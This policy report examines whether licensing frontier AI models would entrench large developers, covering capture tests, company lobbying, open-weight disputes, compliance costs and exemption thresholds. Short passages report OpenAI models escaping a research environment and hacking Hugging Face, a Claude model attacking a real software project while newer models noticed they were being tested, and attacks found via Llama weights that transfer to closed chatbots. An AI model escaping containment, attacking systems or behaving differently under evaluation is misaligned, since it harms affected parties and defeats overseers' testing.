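The White House has preferred voluntary promises. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and in early December they agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

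The companies didn't set a date for the auditors to finish, and the auditors' independence is a separate problem. A newcomer can ignore the accord and still release a model, so it is not a legal barrier to entry. It could become an informal one if large customers began to require the same safeguards, but there is no evidence of that yet.

Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to a new model 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it. This requirement alone would create a waiting period rather than a licence, because the developer could release the model after the 45 days. The delay would be short compared with drug or device approval, but it would still be hardest on start-ups.

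Another proposal comes much closer to what Altman asked for in 2023. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report, the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would cover only the most capable models and would override state AI laws.

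The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Whether the draft would create a licence depends on what happens if the government does nothing. If a developer may release its model unless officials object in time, a slow or understaffed agency cannot delay a release for long, but it may let a dangerous model through. If the developer must wait for a decision, as American drug companies have had to since 1962, the same agency can hold up a safe model indefinitely.

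The right to go to court would also be worth less to a start-up, which might run out of money before winning its case.

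## Are large AI developers seeking licences to keep rivals out?

Since 2023, when Altman urged senators to license AI, critics have accused the biggest AI developers of wanting regulation because it would hurt their rivals. The accusation is about what the companies intend and what they have persuaded governments to do, so studies of drug and cement regulation can't settle it.

### A test for capture

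Carpenter's model of drug approval showed how an honest regulator can favour big firms, and he thinks people diagnose capture too readily. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the example of an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, to a railway president. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railway regulator, because the regulator would adopt the railways' point of view over time. The letter shows only what one lawyer expected, though scholars have long quoted it as evidence of capture.

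Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- Say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for someone else to prove wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

A firm's motive to keep rivals out is a reason to investigate, but neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to prove that the firm sought a rule for that purpose. Carpenter and Moss accept that a test this strict will miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board's limits on new airlines come closest to passing, but even there they find it hard to prove what the airlines intended and did.

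The first requirement is the hardest to meet. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld to define the public interest. This is little help with frontier models, because Congress has not passed a safety law for them. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that nobody has found an objective way to identify capture, because the usual definition depends on a judgement about what benefits the public.

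A reasonable standard for AI rules is that they should make catastrophic misuse or loss of control less likely, treat equally dangerous models alike, and cost no more than those aims require. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary will reject this standard and see almost any licence as regulatory capture.

The test also applies to rules that are too weak, so a company that defeats a good safety law can be as guilty of capture as one that obtains a bad law. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets a useful rule weakened or removed, and they think most recent complaints about capture are of this kind.

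### What the companies have asked for

The United States does not yet license frontier models, so there is no licensing policy to judge against the public interest. For now, the evidence is limited to the policies that large AI developers have sought.

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also objected to the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for changes and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned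 a rival developer, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

By the summer of 2026 the leaders of three top developers had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares them:

| Proposal | Existing body it resembles | Main power |
|---|---|---|
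| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a release from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers | Voluntary reviews before release, which could become compulsory |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led forum would certify companies and countries, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage |

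Only Amodei's plan would clearly require premarket government approval from the start. He wrote that officials should be able to stop or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The companies differ more over state laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a weaker version of a Massachusetts safety bill than the one Anthropic had endorsed weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version required independent testing every six months, public reports of the results, and civil penalties, none of which were in OpenAI's version.

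The industry's campaign money has also gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted as a company. Even so, these donations suggest that the industry is not united behind strict licensing.

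AI policy experts seem to worry more about weak rules than strict ones. For a 2024 paper, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. These fears are weaker evidence than a finding that industry influence has had such effects.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in news coverage. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 examples in 100 articles, according to the AI Accountability Lab's summary. The articles were published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. The count is good evidence that companies lobby hard and in many ways, but it doesn't establish that these tactics changed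 a law, so it can't meet the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic has asked for the strictest rules, so it attracts most of the suspicion. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses it of using fear to obtain regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He predicts that models will wait in long queues for approval, like drivers at a motor vehicle office, while China carries on without such queues. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

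Anthropic has a large business to protect. Its annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in August 2026, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The most obvious threat to its prices is an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, that is nearly as good as its own. Requiring approval before release would be hardest on open-weight models, because a sensible regulator would demand more evidence before approving them. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it if a danger appears, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

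Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Kahn, Amodei points out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer about small start-ups, but it is less convincing about the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear, because a developer close to the frontier would not be exempt.

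But a rule written for safety reasons would also cover developers close to the frontier, because their models are the dangerous ones, and would be stricter about releases that nobody can undo. We would expect the terms Anthropic proposes from a company worried about catastrophe or from one worried about cheap rivals. By the test of Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, it is therefore possible but not proven that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs.

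A third possible motive is a wish to know the rules in advance. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and it later intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both companies learned that officials could hold up a release without any settled procedure. They might reasonably prefer a formal test, even a strict one, regardless of its effect on their rivals.

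Kahn replies to Sacks more generally by pointing to restaurants in San Francisco. They have to follow food safety rules, which big chains probably find easier than small cafés do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is partly fair, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

### Who signed the open-weight letter?

In July 2026, a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of improper distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than training from scratch.

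On 24 July dozens of companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models (reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). They argue that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and stop the technology from concentrating in a few hands. They concede that developers lose control of a model once they release it, but argue that release lets more people find its flaws and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

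Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign the letter supporting open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and Musk's SpaceX but not Anthropic. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said the missing names were far more interesting than the signatures, according to The Next Web.

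Amodei explained his reasons in a statement Anthropic published. He agreed with the letter that open models widen access and strengthen competition, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disagreed that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while a defence would take years. He wanted compulsory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones.

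Amodei also rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. He argued that terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would protect American developers from competition without stopping an attack. His position counts in Anthropic's favour, because such a ban would have been the clearest available case of capture. However, he was answering accusations at the time, and supporting the ban would have been embarrassing.

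The measures he does support would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Besides testing, he wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already share information through an industry group to detect distillation. He gives a security reason for each measure, mainly that an authoritarian government might use powerful AI to gain military superiority or repress its own people.

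The signatories have commercial interests too. The State of AI notes that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so it gains if thousands of organisations run their own models. Many other signatories sell computing power or build apps on other companies' models, so they benefit from cheap models. Signing also required little of the closed developers, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing a model. Whether a company signed is therefore weak evidence of whether it is acting in the public interest or trying to keep rivals out.

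### An agreement to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international way of slowing AI development, because no company felt able to slow down alone. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

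On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. The exchange took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Within a week, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to give customers slower progress than competition would have produced. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking the government for regulation (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

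American competition law makes much the same distinction. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of railways that had campaigned for laws that would harm competing truckers. Companies may generally lobby together for a law, even one they hope will damage a rival, but they may not privately agree to restrict what they sell. The plaintiffs will have to show that the four companies made an agreement, and public statements of support on a single day may not be enough to prove it.

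Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, whereas Altman said the work could begin without an exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Lawfare argues instead that uncertainty about the law already discourages useful cooperation on safety and that the government should give clearer protection.

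Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on who has to join it. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead of a rival and work at half speed for a year. They make six months' progress while the rival makes twelve, so their lead disappears. If the rival has to work at half speed too, the leaders stay ahead, and the rival needs a year instead of six months to reach the point where the leaders started. The leaders may also save money on training, so an agreement among them could be profitable even without a lead to protect.

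Leading developers are better off if everyone slows down than if they slow down alone. A general slowdown also makes more sense for safety, because the least careful developer would catch up if only the leaders slowed. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the terms of a slowdown, but it doesn't show that the safety concern is false.

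Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its sincerity than essays. After OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A company that had invented the danger to burden its rivals would have little reason to stop its own work, although OpenAI also had a reputation to repair.

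### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how sincere and selfish supporters can back the same rule without ever meeting. Some American states ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day.

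The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies this to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The large developers would presumably be the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but in AI the roles overlap. The employees who signed the July statement may truly fear what they are building, and many of them presumably own shares in their company. It may be impossible to say which motive is the real one.

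Yandle's account also doesn't show whether a rule is good, since the Baptists may be right about drink even if bootleggers profit from the ban. It is more useful for finding the parts of a rule that serve only the bootleggers. In 1977, for example, Congress in effect required new coal power stations to install equipment that removes sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, but power stations could often have cut pollution more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. The requirement protected mines in the East, whose coal contained more sulphur.

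For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a term that burdens rivals without making anyone safer, such as the ban on Chinese models that Amodei rejected. A requirement to test every equally capable model for the same dangers would not raise the same suspicion, even if Anthropic found it easier to meet than its rivals did.

### Motive is a poor guide to effect

Nobody has yet shown that large AI developers captured American policy to keep rivals out. They have a motive, and some of them have asked for rules that could serve it. But OpenAI and Meta resisted binding rules in California, and the United States has not adopted a licensing scheme. The charge of corrosive capture is at least as plausible, because SB 1047 failed after companies campaigned against it. That charge isn't proven either, since Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto and people still disagree about whether the bill was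 good.

Internal documents like the minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting could change this conclusion. The antitrust lawsuit might uncover some if it gets far enough that the companies must hand over their messages.

Even if large AI developers admitted that they wanted licences to keep rivals out, that would not tell us what a licence would do. In two other industries, legislators who judged a law by the industry's motives would have been wrong about its effects. Doctors with a business to protect campaigned for midwifery laws that saved mothers' lives, and cement makers fought clean air rules that, by Ryan's estimate, made the larger established firms richer.

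## How far does the evidence from other industries carry over to frontier AI?

Frontier AI does not closely match any industry that economists have studied. Its products are as unfamiliar as a new kind of heart device, and developers replace them every few months. As with a nuclear reactor, an accident could hurt people who never bought the product. The table compares frontier AI with four other kinds of product on the features that seemed to decide whether approval was worthwhile. The entries are rough judgements.

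| Feature | New drugs and stents | Familiar low-risk devices | Airliners | Reactors | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of approval relative to development | High | High for small firms | Large, but hard to separate | High for a new design | Low for leaders, rising for followers |
| Experience with the product | New products, familiar dangers | Decades | Decades, with some new parts | Decades for the usual designs | A few years |
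| Do tests predict harm? | Usually, if the harm is common | Usually | Usually, for known kinds of failure | Partly, since accidents are rare | Partly |
| Threat of lawsuits | Weak where the cause is hard to prove | Strong | Strong | Limited by law | Weak for a catastrophe |
| Harm to people who are not customers | Low | Low | Moderate | Very high | Possibly very high |
| Time between new versions | Years | Years | A decade or more | Decades | Months |

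### Can a regulator test a frontier model?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that FDA-style approval depends on conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet. Carpenter is the political scientist who modelled how an honest drug regulator can favour big firms.

A regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug is a single molecule, and patients get the same one that the company tested. But anyone with enough access to an AI model can change it after testing, by training it further on new examples or connecting it to software that lets it act. It is unclear which of these changes should make it a new product. Such changes also make it hard to pool evidence, because a problem with one version may not exist in another.

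The regulator also has to know what to look for. Many drugs can damage the liver, so trials check for liver damage and statisticians can estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Testers can try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model, but they mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this kind of testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not allow for a large enough fall in house prices.

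Frontier AI also differs in when harm can occur. A drug that fails its trials is usually not sold, but a dangerous model can do harm before its release if someone steals it.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic and proposes a detailed scheme based on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, it would agree a list of safety requirements with the regulator, and afterwards it would have to show by experiment that the model met each one. Salvador argues that this is practical because frontier developers all work in similar stages and there are few enough frontier models for officials to examine each one closely.

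The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Salvador says two of the hardest problems are writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments that prove a model meets them. Carpenter and Ezell think the missing conditions could develop over time, as they did for drugs. The American drug law of 1906 let officials remove bad products but not block new ones, and the modern system took most of a century to evolve. But Carpenter and Ezell caution that AI's worst risks might materialise before regulators have learned enough.

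Salvador relies too much on aviation's safety record. The main evidence for the scheme is that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The fault was in a new feature of the aircraft, and a frontier model consists largely of new features.

Tests have improved since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Such a test measures a dangerous ability directly. Predicting whether a model will misuse that ability is harder. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed a case in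 which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that the scenario was a test. This problem doesn't arise in drug trials, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

Lawsuits are unlikely to make up for weak tests. Salvador points out that victims would struggle to prove negligence when nobody fully understands how the model works, and that the damages might bankrupt the developer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer with assets of $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million. It therefore has no financial reason to buy a $200 million safeguard. When the possible harm is that large, even the richest developer has incentives as weak as those of a small device maker.

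Many of the people a frontier model harms might never have used it, so reviews and reputation would not protect them as they seem to protect people who hire a plumber. This makes the case for requiring approval stronger for frontier AI than for most of the products in the table, but the available tests are less reliable.

### What would compliance cost?

The most detailed cost estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted stricter rules than those under discussion, so it had a reason to find that complying would be cheap. But it priced the strictest draft of the Act then being considered and made some cautious assumptions, including San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one.

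The table gives its results for models of three sizes, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The last column applies the free-entry model from Section 1, in which the number of firms plus one is inversely proportional to the square root of the fixed cost. A 1 percent rise in the fixed cost therefore lowers the number of firms plus one by about 0.5 percent.

| Training operations | Investment to build the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment | Fall in number of firms plus one |
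|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% | 0.7% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% | 0.1% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% | 0.04% |

These effects are too small to remove even one firm from a market of nine. The shares are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. Compliance would add nearly 3 percent to that cost, and the number of firms plus one would still fall by less than 1.5 percent.

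A critic of regulation reached an estimate of a similar order of magnitude. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with an early version of the state's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000.

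Answers from chatbots are weak evidence, and *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, published by Rinehart's employer, the American Enterprise Institute, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". New York has also changed the law since then. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), legislators agreed to lower the penalties and to cover developers based on a revenue threshold of $500 million. Even the highest first-year estimate is about 0.1 percent of that threshold.

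Compliance takes a much larger share of the budget for ordinary AI products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system and make up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. The amount in euros is lower than The Future Society's estimate, but these products are far cheaper to build.

All these figures are for laws that let a developer release its model without permission. A licence would cost more, but it would have to cost far more to change the number of leading developers. In the free-entry model, the fixed cost must rise by 23 percent before a market of nine firms shrinks to eight. For an AI model that costs €2 billion to build, the increase would be about €470 million, roughly what NuScale spent on its first reactor certification.

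Current training costs are uncertain. Salvador cites forecasts that a single model will cost $1 billion to train by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, but these may be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. At The Future Society's 2023 prices, each of those models would have required an investment of less than €2 billion. Approval would still be a small expense compared with that investment.

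### Why followers could pay more

A follower can build a model with last year's abilities for much less than the leader spent, but testing it may cost as much as it cost the leader. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, but its example is the cost of answering a question, not of training. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability seems to be falling more slowly, though still very fast. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gains from better algorithms alone at about sixfold a year.

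Salvador cites a 2024 projection that a model which then cost more than $150 million to train would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If approval cost $1 million throughout, it would have added less than 1 percent to the cost of training in 2024. In 2028 it would double the cost, and the free-entry model predicts six firms instead of nine. By 2030 approval would cost at least ten times as much as training, and only two of the nine firms would remain.

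This example exaggerates the effect, because followers also have to pay their staff. The Future Society assumed salaries of €41 million a year regardless of model size, although a start-up could manage with far less. The cost of approval might also fall. Salvador expects regulators and developers to reuse tests from earlier approvals, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance.

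Whether developers who follow the leading firms should have to pay licensing costs depends on the kind of danger their models pose. If a model is dangerous because it can find flaws in today's software, a copy that appears after engineers have fixed those flaws may do little harm. But if the model can help someone make a virus, a cheap copy is just as dangerous as the original. Exempting developers with small budgets would protect competition in both cases, but in the second it would also leave dangerous models unlicensed.

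### What would a wait cost?

Senator Warner's blocked bill would have given officials access to a new model 45 days before its release. Drug companies wait much longer. The FDA's median review took 11 months in 2022, according to a study that Salvador cites, down from 32.5 months in 1980.

In AI, 45 days is about half the best closed models' lead over the best open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

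If only the leader has to wait 45 days, a follower three months behind closes half the gap. If both have to wait, the gap stays the same, but a start-up with nothing else to sell probably suffers more than an established firm with other products. A start-up that spends $20 million a month needs another $30 million to get through the wait.

Falling prices make the wait more expensive. If the price of a given AI ability falls 13-fold a year, it drops by about 27 percent in 45 days and by 88 percent in ten months, the average delay for a Class II medical device. A device maker can probably still charge much the same price after ten months, but an AI developer selling an ability that others already offer would have lost most of its revenue per user. The research on drugs and devices therefore probably understates how much an equally long delay would hurt AI start-ups.

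The delay could be shorter than 45 days in practice because officials can test a model while the developer finishes its own checks. Salvador notes that most experiments on a model, once set up, are much quicker than a clinical trial or a flight test.

Leading developers could also gain an advantage from experience with the regulator. The FDA reviewed drugs faster for companies with more past applications. A developer that submits a model every few months would become familiar to an AI regulator within a year or two, while the regulator would have no experience with a newcomer.

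Secret rules would add to that advantage. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models, which gave the government no power to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it. A start-up can't prepare for a test if it isn't allowed to see the requirements. Publishing them would probably shorten the wait, as it seems to have done for medical devices.

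### Models that nobody can recall

Even cheap, quick approval poses a different problem for open-weight developers. Regulators in other industries rely heavily on being able to act after approval, as the FAA does when it grounds an aircraft. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall their copies, add a safeguard to them or block a dangerous user.

A regulator would therefore have only one chance to get the decision right. It would have to judge both the version the developer submitted and every version that users might make, including those with the safeguards removed. Carpenter and Ezell add that those who deploy such models may lack the expertise and resources to test them as rigorously as the original developer. An open release can also weaken other companies' safeguards. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes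 how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama model to find attacks that also worked on closed chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Even a regulator with no wish to protect closed developers might therefore refuse an open model while approving an equally capable closed one. Such refusals could seriously weaken competition, because open-weight models are among the leaders' closest and cheapest rivals. They could also burden the wrong companies. An American licence can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model in China, so it might hold back Amazon's Ergo while Kimi spread through other countries.

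Carpenter and Ezell think this makes international agreement more important for AI than for drugs. They also give a reason not to assume that the weakest rules will prevail. European drug regulation used to be looser than American, and Europe moved toward the American standard.

The open-weight lag helps regulators somewhat, since they can study a closed model for several months before an open one catches up. The lag may be longer for some dangerous abilities than for general ones. Epoch AI estimated the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Engineers could fix many of the flaws an open model could exploit in that time, but it is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

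### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some people think a fall in the number of developers, which this report has so far treated as a drawback, could make AI safer. Vipra and Korinek, who set out both sides, note that rivals in a race may neglect safety research and release models too early. A responsible company without close competitors could take its time, and officials would have fewer companies to watch. There is some evidence for the concern about racing. Salvador cites a 2024 news report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 also said that no company felt able to slow down alone.

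A monopolist's profits could pay for more chips and researchers, so dangerous abilities might arrive sooner. A company that dominated the market would also have more money and more reason to capture its regulator. If most of the economy depended on one model, a single flaw could cause widespread failures at once. Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to newcomers while holding leading developers to high safety standards, perhaps through licences.

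They expected a strong tendency toward monopoly at the frontier, because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. OpenAI was the clear leader when they wrote. Three years later, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell leading models, and open-weight developers are close behind. The outcome is still uncertain. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possible markets, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build one. The leading developers are well placed to earn large profits in only one. Concentration could also increase without any licence. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that the dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash.

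Nobody has measured whether competition or concentration is more dangerous in AI. The best evidence from other industries comes from US airlines and nuclear power stations. Both industries became more competitive while a strict regulator kept its power over safety, and neither became measurably more dangerous. A government therefore does not need to limit the number of AI developers to make them careful, as long as its regulator can recognise an unsafe model. The FAA and the NRC had decades of experience with aircraft and reactors, and no AI regulator yet has comparable experience with AI models.

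## Can thresholds spare small developers without leaving dangerous models unexamined?

Most AI developers are small, and few of their models could cause a catastrophe. Testing every model would impose a fixed cost on thousands of firms for little benefit, so legislators usually set a threshold and exempt everyone below it. Such an exemption is safe only if small firms pose little danger. In other industries this was often untrue, and some firms stayed small on purpose to keep their exemption.

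### Why French firms stopped at 49 employees

French labour law used to impose much heavier duties on firms once they reached 50 employees. A firm had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many firms stayed just below the threshold, and far more had exactly 49 employees than 50.

Economists call this pile-up "bunching" and use it to estimate what a rule costs. They fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the threshold to estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. Suppose there are fewer firms than expected with 50 to 59 employees, but the expected number with 60 or more. A firm that would employ 59 people without the rule must then be almost indifferent between growing to that size and stopping at 49. If stopping at 49 costs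 it €30,000 a year in lost profit, the rule must cost it about the same.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used a model of this kind in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found that the French rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Small firms gained from the rules, workers lost the most, and large firms also lost. The method can mislead if firms lie about their size. Some French firms probably did, since the bulge at 49 employees is smaller in payroll records than in tax records.

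The threshold also affected invention. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2022) found that firms just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate, and increased their innovation less when their export markets grew. It estimates that the rules reduced French innovation by 5.8 percent, with the whole loss in minor improvements. A firm with a major invention could expect to grow far past 50 employees, so the rules gave it little reason to hold back. An AI start-up with a major breakthrough would probably not hold back to avoid a safety test either.

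### What exemptions missed

American banks face extra rules once their assets pass fixed thresholds. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets faces supervision by a federal consumer agency and a cap that roughly halved the average fee on debit card payments. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below this threshold slowed their growth after the Act.

A higher threshold left a more serious gap. In 2018 Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the rules from $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, and the government protected every depositor because it feared a wider panic. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also weak supervision and the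 lighter rules.

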